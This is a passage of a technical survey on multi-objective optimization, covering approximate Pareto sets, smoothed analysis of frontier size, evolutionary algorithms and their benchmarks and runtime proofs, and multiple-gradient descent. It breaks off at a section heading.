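An ε-Pareto set contains, for every feasible option, one that is at most 1 + ε times as bad on each objective. The usual theory assumes that all objective values are positive because this definition uses ratios. In 2000, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved that a small ε-Pareto set always exists by dividing the space of objective values into a grid. Herzel, Bazgan and colleagues sharpened the argument in *One-Exact Approximate Pareto Sets* (2019) by leaving one objective undivided.

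Suppose two objectives, f1 and f2, take values from 1 to a million, and ε = 0.1. The range of f2 can be covered by 145 bands, each with an upper end 1.1 times its lower end, because 1.1^145 is just over a million. An ε-Pareto set can be built by keeping one option with the lowest f1 from each band that contains a feasible option. Any other option in the band has an f1 at least as high, and its f2 is within a factor of 1.1 of the kept option's. The set therefore has at most 145 options, however many efficient options there are.

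With three objectives, bands for f2 and f3 produce 145² (about 21,000) cells. With ten objectives, the bound is about 2.8 × 10^19. But for a fixed number of objectives, the bound grows slowly with the range and the accuracy. Raising the upper limit from a million to a million million only doubles the number of bands, and lowering ε to 0.01 increases the number to 1,389. For the 50 items with weights and profits 2^i, 364 bands cover every selection except the empty one.

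The resulting set is exact on f1, since it always contains an option with an f1 at least as low. Herzel and colleagues show that exactness on two objectives can require exponentially many options. This happens when any third objective is added to a two-objective problem whose frontier has exponentially many points, because a set that is exact on the original two objectives must include an option for every point on that frontier.

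### The gap theorem

The grid argument proves that a small set exists but gives no method for finding the best option in each band. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis reduced that task to the *gap problem*. Given a target vector b and a tolerance δ > 0, an algorithm must either return an option with fi(x) ≤ bi for every i, or correctly report that no option has fi(x) ≤ bi/(1 + δ) for every i. If some option meets the first set of bounds but none meets the second, either answer is allowed.

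For a fixed number of objectives, an algorithm can construct an ε-Pareto set in time polynomial in the problem size and 1/ε if and only if the gap problem can be solved in time polynomial in the problem size and 1/δ.

The construction solves the gap problem for every target whose coordinates are powers of 1 + δ within the relevant range, where δ satisfies (1 + δ)² = 1 + ε. For any option x, at least one target has every coordinate between (1 + δ)fi(x) and (1 + δ)²fi(x). Since x is better than this target by a factor of at least 1 + δ on every objective, the algorithm cannot report that no such option exists. It must therefore return an option that meets the target, which is within a factor 1 + ε of x on every objective. For two objectives with the earlier ranges and ε = 0.1, this takes about 290² ≈ 84,000 targets.

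Conversely, suppose we have an ε-Pareto set with ε = δ. If one of its members meets the target, we return it. Otherwise, no option is better than the target by a factor of 1 + δ, because the member that approximates such an option would meet the target.

The gap problem can be easier than optimising one objective under strict limits on the others. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis give the example of finding many short paths between two nodes of a network such that no two paths share a link. The objectives are the number of paths and the length of the longest one. If there are k such paths of length at most b, a known algorithm finds k/2 paths of length at most 2b, which gives an ε-Pareto set with ε = 1. But if b is a strict limit, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the greatest possible number of paths, unless P = NP. Constructing an ε-Pareto set is also NP-hard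 for some smaller ε.

*Approximating Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2023) reports that solving the gap problem is not enough in general to compute a set that is exact on even some of the objectives. A set that is exact on one objective, f1, requires a more powerful subroutine. Herzel and colleagues show that the subroutine needed finds an option at least as good on f1 as any option within given limits on the other objectives, though the option it finds may exceed those limits by a factor of at most 1 + δ.

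### Convex and discrete problems

In some problems with linear objectives, any mixture of feasible options is also feasible, as when a network operator divides traffic between several routes. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis prove that an ε-Pareto set for these convex problems can be computed in polynomial time exactly when the corresponding single-objective problem can be approximated to the same accuracy in polynomial time. Their algorithm minimises weighted sums of the objectives for a carefully chosen grid of weights, and mixtures of the resulting solutions approximate the whole frontier.

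In a discrete problem, solutions cannot be mixed, and an easy single-objective version no longer guarantees that the frontier is easy to approximate. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis give a sufficient condition based on the *exact version* of the problem, which is to decide whether any solution has a cost of exactly B. If an algorithm can do this quickly when all the costs are small whole numbers, the frontier can be approximated efficiently. The algorithm in the proof solves the gap problem by rounding the costs to small whole numbers and packing the objectives into one number, as hundreds, tens and units make up a decimal number. It then checks every total that would meet the target. This method works for shortest paths and spanning trees, and for matching with a randomised algorithm.

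An s–t cut divides the nodes of a network into a group containing s and a group containing t. Polynomial-time algorithms can find a minimum-cost cut when each link has one cost, but when each link has two, no algorithm can construct an ε-Pareto set in time polynomial in the size of the network and 1/ε, unless P = NP.

The proof starts from the NP-hard problem of dividing 2n nodes into equal halves with as few links as possible between them. It adds two nodes, s and t, and links each to every original node. A cut that separates s from t then severs the link from s to each original node in t's group, and the link from t to each original node in s's group. The first objective is the number of original nodes in t's group. The second is n² times the number of original nodes in s's group, plus the number of original links severed. For ε slightly below 1/n³, any cut within a factor 1 + ε of the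 best equal division in both objectives must itself be a best equal division, so an ε-Pareto set would contain the answer to the original problem. The argument does not rule out an efficient algorithm for a fixed accuracy such as ε = 0.1.

### The smallest approximate frontier

A polynomial number of options can still be too many for a person to examine. When there are two objectives and an algorithm can exactly minimise each under a limit on the other, a greedy method finds the smallest ε-Pareto set. It starts at one end of the frontier, picks the farthest option that still covers that end, and repeats from the first option not yet covered.

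In the running example with ε = 0.1, an option y covers the values of x from y/√1.1 to 2 − (2 − y)/√1.1. This interval is about 0.093 long, so at least 22 options are needed to cover all values from 0 to 2. The greedy method uses exactly 22.

For many discrete problems with two objectives, minimising one objective under a limit on the other is NP-hard, but good approximations exist. *Small Approximate Pareto Sets for Bi-objective Shortest Paths and Other Problems* (Diakonikolas and Yannakakis, 2008) shows that, in such cases, an algorithm can find an ε-Pareto set at most twice as large as the smallest one. It also proves that improving on this factor is NP-hard for shortest paths and spanning trees.

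The hardness proof uses the problem of dividing a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, with ε = 0.1, each route has one stage for each number a, with a choice of two roads at each stage. One road costs 6 + 0.6a and takes 6 hours, and the other costs 6 and takes 6 + 0.6a hours. Every route's cost and duration add up to 39.6, so every route is efficient. The extreme routes are (18, 21.6) and (21.6, 18), and together they cover all the others. A single route covers both extremes only if it is exactly (19.8, 19.8), which requires dividing the numbers into two groups with equal sums. Here 1 + 2 = 3, so one route is enough. In general, deciding whether one route is enough or two are needed is as hard as deciding whether the numbers can be divided this way.

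Vassilvitskii and Yannakakis proved in 2005 that 3 is the best factor an efficient general method can guarantee for two objectives if it relies only on a solution to the gap problem. Bazgan, Jamain and Vanderpooten show in *Approximate Pareto sets of minimal size for multi-objective optimization problems* that, unless P = NP, 3 is also the best possible factor for a knapsack problem with two kinds of profit and a fixed capacity. For three or more objectives, solving the gap problem does not guarantee any constant factor, but Diakonikolas and Yannakakis show that a constant factor is possible for three objectives if the algorithm may use a slightly larger ε.

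### What weighted sums guarantee

Weighted sums miss unsupported points, but when all m objectives are positive and minimised, for every option x there is a supported option y whose value in each objective is at most m times that of x. With weights wi = 1/fi(x), the weighted sum at x is m, so an option y that minimises the sum has a sum of at most m. Since every term is positive, each term fi(y)/fi(x) is also at most m, which gives fi(y) ≤ m fi(x) for each i.

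In *The Power of the Weighted Sum Scalarization for Approximating Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2019), Bazgan, Ruzika and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that comes arbitrarily close to this factor, and show that supported options cannot do better in general. For example, among the vectors (0.01, 1.98), (1, 1) and (1.98, 0.01), no weights select (1, 1), and each of the others is 1.98 times as bad as (1, 1) on one objective. Bazgan and colleagues also prove that the factors greater than 1 add up to at most slightly more than m, so with two objectives, a supported option can be nearly twice as bad on one only if it is no worse on the other.

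Maximisation has no such guarantee. If the vectors are (1, 2000), (1000, 1000) and (2000, 1), weighted sums never select the middle one. Each of the others is 1,000 times worse than the middle vector on one objective, and larger numbers can make this factor arbitrarily large. This limitation holds whether or not P = NP, because it concerns which options weights can select.

### Slightly random inputs

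The example with weights and profits 2^i requires very precise numbers. *Smoothed analysis*, which Spielman and Teng introduced in 2001, studies worst-case inputs that an opponent chooses but cannot control exactly. In Röglin's version for the knapsack problem, the opponent chooses the profits freely. For each weight, the opponent chooses only an interval of length 1/φ between 0 and 1, and the weight is then drawn uniformly and independently from that interval. If φ = 1, every weight is uniformly random between 0 and 1. As φ grows, the opponent controls the weights more precisely and the model approaches the worst case.

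For n items, the expected number of efficient selections is at most n²φ + 1. With 50 items and weights controlled to within 0.01 (φ = 100), the bound is 250,001, compared with about 1.1 × 10^15 selections in the worst case. The expected running time of the Nemhauser–Ullmann algorithm is of order n³φ.

1. All total weights lie between 0 and n. Divide this range into slices so thin that two selections almost never fall in the same slice. It is then enough to count the slices that contain an efficient selection.
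2. Consider a slice from t to t + η. Let the *winner* be the most profitable selection with weight at most t, and the *loser* the lightest selection that is more profitable than the winner. The slice contains an efficient selection exactly when it contains the loser.
3. The loser is heavier than the winner, so it includes some item i that the winner lacks. Fix all the weights except that of item i. This determines the best selection without item i, and also which selection with item i is the lightest one that earns more. The unknown weight adds the same amount to every selection with item i, so it cannot change which one is lightest. The loser therefore falls in the slice only if the weight of item i lies in a particular interval of length η, which has probability at most φη.
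4. Adding over the n items gives a probability of at most nφη for each slice. Adding over slices with a total length of n gives n²φ, and the empty selection adds 1.

The bound cannot be improved much, because Brunsch and Röglin (2010), in *Lower Bounds for the Smoothed Number of Pareto optimal Solutions*, construct problems that nearly reach it. They repeatedly add an item, or a group of items, that is heavier and more profitable than everything before it. Each addition doubles the number of points on the frontier, because the selections with the new item form a second copy, and neither copy dominates the other. Controlling the data to within 1/φ allows about log2 φ such doublings, which multiply the number of points by about φ.

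The bound of order n²φ also holds when only some selections are feasible and the objective without noise is not linear, so it covers routes, spanning trees and round trips in a network with n links. A short list can still be hard to find. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through every city, and Beier and Vöcking showed that slight randomness in the distances does not make it solvable in expected polynomial time. Their result assumes that NP is not contained in ZPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve without error in expected polynomial time. This assumption is somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, and the refutations of October 2026 do not affect it.

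### More objectives

The bounds grow quickly with the number of objectives. Suppose that one objective is arbitrary and the other d are linear with slightly random coefficients. Röglin and Teng proved the first polynomial bound in 2009, but it was roughly n^97 for four objectives, according to *Pareto Optimal Solutions for Smoothed Analysts* (Moitra and O'Donnell, 2010). That paper reduced the bound to 2(4φd)^(d(d+1)/2) n^(2d), which is of order n^6 for four objectives and fixed φ. *Improved Smoothed Analysis of Multiobjective Optimization* (Brunsch and Röglin, 2011) lowered the power of φ to d for noise whose probability density has a single peak.

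Completely random coefficients can also produce long frontiers. *Lower Bounds for the Average and Smoothed Number of Pareto Optima* (Goyal and Rademacher, 2011) proves a lower bound on the expected number of efficient selections when all 2^n selections are feasible and the coefficients are independent and symmetric around zero. The table compares this lower bound with the upper bound for single-peaked noise, both for 50 items.

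| Number of objectives | Order of the upper bound | Expected number for 50 items with random coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | n²φ | at least 25 |
| 3 | n⁴φ² | at least 306 |
| 4 | n⁶φ³ | at least 2,456 |

For ten objectives, the lower bound exceeds five million. Noise therefore prevents the frontier from growing exponentially with the number of items, but it does not keep the frontier small when there are many objectives.

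An algorithm that compares all pairs of options takes time that grows with the square of the list's length, so a bound on the average length is not enough to bound its average running time. A few very long lists can make the average of the squared length much larger. Brunsch and Röglin also bound the averages of the squared length and of higher powers. Their analysis allows some coefficients to be zero, as when a toll applies only to certain roads. This keeps the bounds polynomial but makes them much weaker, with the power of n rising from 4 to 14 for three objectives.

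### Why lists are short in practice

Exponentially long frontiers require unrealistically precise weights. The expected number of efficient selections from 50 items can approach 2^50 only if φ is about 4.5 × 10^11, which means the opponent must control each weight to within about two parts in a trillion. Measurement and rounding errors usually leave far more uncertainty than this. In the example with weights 2^i, only seven weights exceed 0.01 after dividing by the largest, so noise of about 0.01 hides the pattern in the rest.

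*Finding Regions of Maximum Circularity in Plane Geometric Graphs* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a particular problem, using a version of the theorem in which a solution may use each edge up to n times. It shows that the expected length of its lists is at most of order n²m²φ, where m is the number of edges.

In practice, frontiers can have far fewer points than these bounds suggest. Müller-Hannemann and Weihe studied train connections in the daily timetable of the German railways, with travel time, fare and number of changes as the objectives. Röglin reports that no pair of stations in their experiments had more than eight efficient connections. Smoothed analysis explains why the number need not be exponential, but not why it is this small. Röglin suggests that correlation between the objectives may be responsible. Slower trains are often cheaper, but a route with many detours tends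 to be worse on all three objectives, so a direct connection can dominate it. The random models do not capture this effect because they draw the coefficients of different objectives independently. They also let the opponent choose the structure of the network.

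## Experiments with search algorithms on test problems

The fast algorithms described so far rely on structure, such as linear objectives or selections built up one item at a time. An engineer who tests designs in a simulator may have no formula for the objectives, only their values for each design she tries. *Evolutionary algorithms* suit such problems because they need only those values. They keep a *population* of options, create new ones by combining members (crossover) and changing them at random (mutation), and discard the worst. Few proofs about these methods apply in realistic conditions, so researchers compare them mainly by experiment.

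### Test problems with known frontiers

Researchers build test problems around a frontier chosen in advance so that they can measure how far an algorithm's results are from the true frontier. *Large Language Model-Based Benchmarking Experiment Settings for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization* (Pang and Ishibuchi, 2025) reports that the ZDT and DTLZ families were the usual choice in the 2000s, and that the WFG family joined them in the 2010s.

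ZDT1 has many variables, all between 0 and 1. Its objectives are f1 = x1 and f2 = g(1 − √(x1/g)), where g is 1 plus nine times the average of the other variables. For any fixed x1, f2 is smallest when g = 1, so the efficient options have all the other variables at 0 and the frontier is f2 = 1 − √f1. If an algorithm returns (0.25, 0.8), the researcher knows that (0.25, 0.5) was attainable.

DTLZ problems work with any number of objectives. *A New Mechanism for Maintaining Diversity of Pareto Archive* gives these formulas for DTLZ2 with three:

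f1 = (1 + g) cos(πx1/2) cos(πx2/2)
f2 = (1 + g) cos(πx1/2) sin(πx2/2)
f3 = (1 + g) sin(πx1/2)

Here g is the sum of (xi − 0.5)² over the remaining variables. The frontier is the part of the unit sphere where no objective is negative. The variables x1 and x2 determine the position on the sphere, and the others determine the distance from it.

Other problems in the ZDT and DTLZ families isolate particular difficulties. *Simple Extensions of Single-Objective Acquisition Functions and Hedge Strategies* (2026) uses ZDT4 because it has many local optima and DTLZ7 because its frontier has 2^(m−1) separate pieces for m objectives.

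Problems built this way can have optima in predictable places. The distance variables are all 0 at the optimum in ZDT1 and all 0.5 in DTLZ2, so an algorithm that drifts towards the edge or the centre of the feasible set has an unearned advantage. *Structural bias in multi-objective optimisation* (Kudela, Bäck and van Stein, 2026) proposes eleven problems for detecting such drift. Their objective values are random and unrelated to the options' positions. If the options that an algorithm finds still cluster in one region over many runs, the cause must be the algorithm.

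Another approach is to pair established single-objective problems. Schäpermeier and Kerschke (2026) note in *BONO-Bench* that this gives more realistic problems but usually leaves the frontier unknown. They build their own problems by combining convex quadratic functions, so they can compute the frontier to any chosen precision.

### One generation of NSGA-II

Deb, Pratap, Agarwal and Meyarivan published NSGA-II in 2002, and it became the most widely used evolutionary algorithm for problems with several objectives. Each generation applies four steps to a population of N options.

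1. Create N new options from the current ones, which gives 2N in total.
2. Put the undominated options in the first front. Set them aside, put the undominated options among the rest in the second front, and continue until every option has a front.
3. Fill the next population with whole fronts, starting with the first, until the next front does not fit.
4. Fill the remaining places from that front with the options that have the largest *crowding distance*.

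To compute crowding distance, the algorithm sorts the front by each objective in turn. For each option, it takes the gap between the two neighbours' values, divides it by the range of that objective over the front, and adds up the results across objectives. The first and last options in each sorted list get an infinite distance. The table shows a generation with N = 4.

| Option | Vector | Front | Crowding distance |
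|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0, 10) | 1 | infinite |
| Q | (1, 7) | 1 | 0.6 |
| R | (2, 6) | 1 | 1.0 |
| S | (6, 2) | 1 | 1.4 |
| T | (10, 0) | 1 | infinite |
| U | (3, 8) | 2 | not needed |
| V | (7, 5) | 2 | not needed |
| W | (8, 9) | 3 | not needed |

Q's neighbours are P and R, so its distance is 2/10 + 4/10 = 0.6. The first front has five options for four places, so the algorithm drops Q, which is in the most crowded part of the front.

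### Splitting the problem with MOEA/D

MOEA/D, which Zhang and Li published in 2007, splits a multi-objective problem into many single-objective subproblems. Each subproblem scores options using its own weights, usually in a weighted sum or Chebyshev function, and the algorithm stores the best option found so far for each one. Subproblems with similar weights are neighbours. The algorithm combines options from neighbouring subproblems to create a new one, which replaces a neighbour's stored option if it scores better under that neighbour's weights.

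Suppose two neighbours both store the vector (2.25, 0.25) from the running example, the new option gives (1, 1), and the reference point is (0, 0). For the first neighbour, with weights 0.5 and 0.5, the Chebyshev score falls from 1.125 to 0.5, so the new option replaces the stored one. For the second, with weights 0.3 and 0.7, the score would rise from 0.675 to 0.7, so the stored option stays.

### Hypervolume and inverted generational distance

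Comparing algorithms requires a measure of how good a whole set of results is. The *hypervolume* is the volume of the region that the set dominates, up to a reference point worse than all its members. For the vectors (0, 4), (1, 1) and (4, 0), with (5, 5) as the reference point, we can add up three rectangles:

- For f1 from 0 to 1, the region extends from f2 = 4 to 5, so its area is 1 × 1 = 1.
- For f1 from 1 to 4, it extends from f2 = 1 to 5, so its area is 3 × 4 = 12.
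- For f1 from 4 to 5, it extends from f2 = 0 to 5, so its area is 1 × 5 = 5.

The hypervolume is 18. The complete frontier of the running example dominates an area of about 22.3, so these three points miss about 4.3.

*Inverted generational distance* (IGD) starts from a list of points on the true frontier. It is the average distance from each to the nearest point the algorithm found, so a smaller value is better. The table compares two sets of efficient options, using the frontier points at x = 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 to compute IGD.

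| Options found | Hypervolume up to (5, 5) | Hypervolume up to (10, 10) | IGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0, 1 and 2 | 18 | 93 | 0.58 |
| x = 0.5, 1 and 1.5 | 20.125 | 92.625 | 0.71 |

The second set has the larger hypervolume with the nearer reference point, but the first set has the larger hypervolume with the farther one. For a reference point (r, r), the ranking changes at r = 9.25. A distant reference point favours sets that include the ends of the frontier, because each end point dominates a long strip of the region that no other point in the set dominates. The first set has the better IGD, so the choice of measure can also decide which algorithm ranks higher.

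Adding an undominated point always increases hypervolume, as long as the point is better than the reference point on every objective. IGD has no such guarantee, and it can give a better (lower) score to a worse result. If the list of frontier points contains only (0, 4) and (4, 0), the single point (2, 2) has an IGD of 2.83 and (1, 1) has an IGD of 3.16, even though (1, 1) dominates (2, 2). Schäpermeier and Kerschke also use the R2 indicator, which takes the best Chebyshev score in the set for each weight and averages these scores over all weights. In its exact form, R2 also improves with every such addition.

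Researchers usually rescale each objective to run from 0 to 1 over the frontier, then set the reference point slightly worse than the nadir point, such as at 1.1 on every objective. Pang and Ishibuchi show that the choice matters little when a three-objective frontier is a triangle with its corners at the best values of two objectives at a time. It matters much more for an inverted triangle, where moving the reference point from 1.1 to 2 pushes most of the points in the best-scoring set to the frontier's boundary. With five objectives, however, 1.1 is too close to the nadir point, and the best-scoring set does not spread over the whole frontier.

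### Selection by hypervolume

An algorithm can also use hypervolume to decide which options to keep. SMS-EMOA, which Beume, Naujoks and Emmerich published in 2007, creates one option at a time and discards the member of the last front whose removal reduces the hypervolume least. For the first front in the NSGA-II example, with (11, 11) as the reference point, the areas that only P, Q, R, S and T dominate are 1, 3, 4, 16 and 2. Plain hypervolume selection therefore drops P, one of the ends that NSGA-II always keeps. With (14, 14) as the reference point, the areas are 4, 3, 4, 16 and 8, and it drops Q instead.

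With two objectives, the dominated region is a staircase, and sorting the points is enough to find its area. With more objectives, the points dominate boxes that overlap in complicated ways. Zheng, Gao and Doerr (2024) report in *A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II* that the best known method for finding each point's contribution to the region's volume takes time of order N^(m/3) for N points and m objectives, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 100 points, N^(m/3) is 10,000 with six objectives and 100 million with twelve. The time to compute crowding distance grows only in proportion to m.

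### When each evaluation is costly

Evolutionary algorithms often evaluate tens of thousands of options, which is impractical if each evaluation is a day-long simulation or a laboratory experiment. *Bayesian optimisation* fits a statistical model to the results so far. The model predicts each objective at untried options and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. A rule called an acquisition function then picks the option that seems most worth evaluating, and the model is refitted after each result.

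One common rule picks the candidate with the largest expected increase in hypervolume. Suppose the results so far are (0, 4), (1, 1) and (4, 0), with (5, 5) as the reference point, and the model predicts that one candidate is equally likely to give (0.25, 2.25) or (2, 3). The first outcome would add 0.75 × 1.75 ≈ 1.31 and the second would add nothing, so the expected increase is about 0.66. Another candidate, certain to give (0.5, 3), would add 0.5, so the rule picks the uncertain one.

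*Adaptive Surrogate-Based Strategy for Accelerating Convergence Speed* (2026) adds predictive models to two evolutionary algorithms, NSGA-II and MOEA/D, and compares the modified versions with the originals on 31 test problems.

### Two benchmark studies from 2026

Schäpermeier and Kerschke created 15 versions of each of 20 kinds of two-objective problem at each of five sizes (2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 variables), or 1,500 problems in total. They gave each algorithm 100,000 evaluations per variable and recorded how quickly it came within each of 101 distances of the best possible score.

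No algorithm was best throughout. Algorithms with small populations progressed fastest at first. MO-CMA-ES, which adapts the direction and size of its random steps to the problem, started slowly but reached the most targets by the end on problems with up to ten variables. On problems with 20 variables, SMS-EMOA finished ahead. On smooth ten-variable problems with a single optimum per objective, SMS-EMOA was the best of the classical algorithms when the frontier was convex, but among the worst when it was concave.

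As a control, random search tried the same options on the convex, straight and concave versions of a problem. It reached the most targets on the convex frontiers, fewer on the straight ones and fewest on the concave ones, so some of the apparent difficulty comes from the hypervolume measure. On a straight frontier, reaching 99% of the greatest possible hypervolume takes 99 evenly spaced points if the nadir point is the reference point, whereas one point can be enough on a sharply convex frontier.

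In *Automatic Generation of Multi-Objective Optimization Benchmark Problems via Evolutionary Algorithms*, Onomura, Araki and colleagues (2026) instead searched for problems that favour a chosen algorithm. A language model wrote and modified formulas for two objectives with five variables. For each problem, they ran NSGA-II and MOEA/D 20 times each and ranked all 40 runs by hypervolume. The problem's score was the difference between the two rank totals, which reaches its maximum of 400 when every run of the favoured algorithm beats every run of the other.

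All five searches for problems that favour NSGA-II reached a score of 400, but only two of the five searches for problems that favour MOEA/D succeeded, with scores of 400 and 226. In a typical problem that favoured NSGA-II, the first objective varied by about 55 units along the frontier and the second by about 4. The first objective largely determined MOEA/D's Chebyshev scores, so MOEA/D's results bunched at one end of the frontier. Rescaling the objectives would address this, so the result reflects a particular version of MOEA/D more than the idea of splitting a problem into subproblems.

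A perfect score can also conceal a tiny difference. In the problem where every MOEA/D run won, the median hypervolumes were 0.9494 and 0.9481.

### Frontier shapes built into the tests

Ishibuchi, Setoguchi and colleagues (2017), in *Performance of Decomposition-Based Many-Objective Algorithms Strongly Depends on Pareto Front Shapes*, questioned the surprisingly good results of algorithms with evenly spread weights on the DTLZ and WFG test problems. *Improved Regularity Model-based EDA for Many-objective Optimization* (2018) points to the similarity between the weights and the frontiers. With three objectives, the possible weights form a triangle, as does the frontier of DTLZ1, so evenly spread weights give search directions spread evenly across the frontier.

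Reversing the sign of every DTLZ1 objective inverts the triangle and breaks this match. After rescaling, the new frontier consists of the vectors with coordinates between 0 and 1 that add up to 2. A line from the ideal point (0, 0, 0) in the direction (w1, w2, w3), where the weights add up to 1, meets the plane of the frontier at (2w1, 2w2, 2w3). This point is on the frontier only if no weight exceeds one half, which is true for a quarter of the search directions. With five objectives, only one direction in 256 reaches the frontier.

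Inverted triangles may also be more realistic. In DTLZ problems with three or more objectives, all but one of the objectives can reach their best values at once, which is unusual in practice. *Regular Pareto Front Shape is not Realistic* (2019) found inverted triangles in test problems whose objectives were generated independently. One response, proposed in *What Weights Work for You?* (2017), is to adjust the weights during the search.

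The old test problems ZDT, DTLZ and WFG remain the default. When Pang and Ishibuchi asked two language models ten times each to suggest test problems, every answer included all three.

### What the running-time theorems prove

Running-time theorems bound how many steps an algorithm needs on a given problem. In *Mathematical Runtime Analysis for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)*, Zheng and Doerr (2021) proved the first such theorems for NSGA-II. One of their test problems, OneMinMax, is to maximise both the number of zeros and the number of ones in a string of n bits. Every string is efficient, and the frontier has n + 1 points. They proved that if the population has at least 4(n + 1) members, NSGA-II finds the whole frontier in an expected number of generations of order n log n.

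1. When the algorithm sorts the population by one objective, strings with the same vector form a block. Only the first and last string in a block can have a neighbour with a different value, so at most two get a positive contribution to their crowding distance. With two objectives, at most four strings per vector have a positive distance, and at least one does.
2. At most 4(n + 1) strings therefore have a positive distance. The population has room for all of them, so the algorithm never loses a vector it has found.
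3. Flipping one random digit of a string with k ones gives k + 1 ones with probability (n − k)/n, so this step takes at most n/(n − k) generations on average. Adding up these waiting times gives the order n log n, and the same argument applies to zeros.

Zheng and Doerr prove that NSGA-II misses a constant fraction of the Pareto frontier for an exponentially long time if its population is only as large as the frontier. In their experiments, it missed about 20%.

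The guarantee no longer holds with three or more objectives. In *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II* (2022), Zheng and Doerr split the string into halves and count the zeros and ones in each, which gives four objectives. With 40 digits, the frontier has 21² = 441 points, but at most 168 strings can have a positive crowding distance. The algorithm chooses among the rest at random, so it can discard every string with a given objective vector. Zheng and Doerr prove that if the population is any fixed multiple of the frontier's size, a constant fraction of the frontier stays missing for an exponentially long time. They prove the same for a three-objective version.

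This happens because crowding distance treats each objective separately. Zheng and Doerr give an example with 400 digits, four objectives and five vectors. One vector equals 100 on every objective. Two have 99 and 101 on the first pair of objectives, one in each order, and 0 and 200 on the second pair. The other two have the same values with the pairs swapped. The vector of 100s is far from the other four, but on each objective its value lies between two close ones. Its crowding distance is only 8/101, or about 0.08, so NSGA-II would discard it first. This cannot happen with two objectives, because sorting undominated vectors by one objective also sorts them by the other, in reverse.

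Experiments had already shown that NSGA-II gets worse as objectives are added, and the proof gives one reason why. Enlarging the population did not fix this in Zheng and Doerr's own experiments. On the four-objective problem with 40 digits, even a population of 112,896 did not find all 441 points in 1,000 generations. GSEMO, a basic algorithm that keeps one string for every undominated vector, found them all after about 88,400 evaluations on average, but keeping that many strings is impractical when the frontier is large.

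### Repairs to NSGA-II

NSGA-III, which Deb and Jain published in 2014, replaces crowding distance with reference points spread across the objective space. *A Mathematical Runtime Analysis of the Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm III (NSGA-III)* (2022) analyses the algorithm on the three-objective problem, where it avoids NSGA-II's failure but requires the user to choose the reference points. SMS-EMOA also avoids this failure, but it has to compute hypervolumes.

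Zheng and colleagues change how crowding distance measures gaps. For each objective, their version sorts the options and finds the closest option to each one among those earlier in the list, measuring closeness by the sum of the differences on all objectives. In the example with five vectors, the crowding distance of (100, 100, 100, 100) rises from 0.08 to 8. They prove that NSGA-II with this change finds the whole frontier in polynomial time on OneMinMax and three similar problems, for any fixed number of objectives. The new distance takes longer to compute than the original, but the time is of no higher order of magnitude than that for sorting the population by dominance.

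Doerr, Ivan and Krejca repair NSGA-II differently, by changing how it breaks ties. *Improved Runtime Guarantees for the SPEA2 Multi-Objective Optimizer* (2025) finds that the performance of SPEA2, another established algorithm, is less sensitive to population size than that of NSGA-II. Opris (2025), in *Towards a Rigorous Understanding of the Population Dynamics of the NSGA-III*, proves that even on OneMinMax, a two-objective problem, NSGA-III is faster than NSGA-II by a factor of the population size divided by n. The theorem covers only populations not much larger than the frontier, so the speedup is slight, growing more slowly than log n.

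These theorems hold for every sufficiently large n, but only on very simple problems. Every string is efficient on OneMinMax, so an algorithm has to spread along the frontier but never has to approach it. *On the Problem Characteristics of Multi-objective Pseudo-Boolean Functions in Runtime Analysis* (2025) adds that problems in this literature usually have straight frontiers, whereas the frontiers of real problems can be curved or broken. Benchmarks cover more varied problems, but their results hold only for the problems and settings tested.

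### When the frontier is unknown

On a real problem, researchers usually have only the *attained frontier*, the undominated results among the options tried. They can still use hypervolume to rank two sets of results, but not to measure how far either set is from the true frontier. For example, Onomura and colleagues rescaled the objectives of their generated problems using the best and worst values in the combined results of all 40 runs, so a high hypervolume means only that a run did well compared with the others. IGD has the same limitation if the list of frontier points comes from the algorithms' own results.

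Agreement between algorithms is weak evidence that they have found the whole frontier. On the broken frontier described earlier, for example, several algorithms could all find only the first piece. Algorithms that share components are especially likely to fail together. Schäpermeier and Kerschke found that NSGA-II, SMS-EMOA and SPEA2 made similar progress when they used the same crossover and mutation, even though they select options differently.

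One new undominated vector proves that a set of results is incomplete, but a further search that finds none does not prove that the set is complete. A benchmark can help a researcher choose an algorithm if its problems resemble the real one in features that the researcher can check, such as the number of variables, the scales of the objectives and the cost of an evaluation. The shape of the frontier also affects how the algorithms rank, but discovering that shape is one of the aims of the search.

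## Experiments with neural networks trained on several objectives

Evolutionary algorithms use only the values of the objectives, but with a neural network, their gradients can also be computed. Training adjusts the network's *parameters*, which may number in the billions, in small steps that lower a *loss*, a measure of its errors on a task. When one network learns several tasks, each task has its own loss, and these losses are the objectives. For example, a driving system might use one network to label the objects in a street scene and estimate their distances.

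The usual approach is to minimise a weighted sum of the losses. Since 2018, researchers have disputed whether methods that treat each task's gradient separately do any better.

### Multiple-gradient descent

Jean-Antoine Désidéri published the *multiple-gradient descent algorithm* (MGDA) in 2012. It looks for steps that lower every loss at once.

1. Compute the gradient of each loss.
2. Find the shortest vector in the convex hull of the gradients, the set of all their weighted averages.
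3. If this vector is zero, stop. Otherwise, take a small step in the opposite direction and repeat.

With two gradients, g1 and g2, the convex hull is a line segment, and a formula gives its shortest vector. The weight on g1 is

α = (g2 − g1)·g2 / ‖g2 − g1‖²,

or the nearer of 0 and 1 if this number falls outside that range. The weight on g2 is 1 − α.

Suppose the gradients are (9, −2) and (−1, 3). Then α = 25/125 = 0.2, and the shortest vector is (1, 2). Its inner product with each gradient is 5, so a small step against it lowers both losses equally. The equally weighted average of the gradients is (4, 0.5), whose inner products with them are 35 and −2.5, so a small step against it lowers the first loss quickly but raises the second.

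MGDA therefore behaves like a weighted sum whose weights change at every step, and the user cannot control which compromise it reaches. In the running example, the gradients are 2x and 2(x − 2). Small steps approach x = 2 when starting from x = 3, and x = 0 when starting from x = −1. From any starting point between 0 and 2, the method stops immediately.

MGDA stops when the first-order condition for efficiency holds, but an inefficient option can also meet this condition. In particular, MGDA stops whenever one loss has a zero gradient, because it can put all the weight on that loss. If a network reaches a poor local minimum of one task's loss, training stops even if the other losses could still fall a long way.

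### The case for separate gradients

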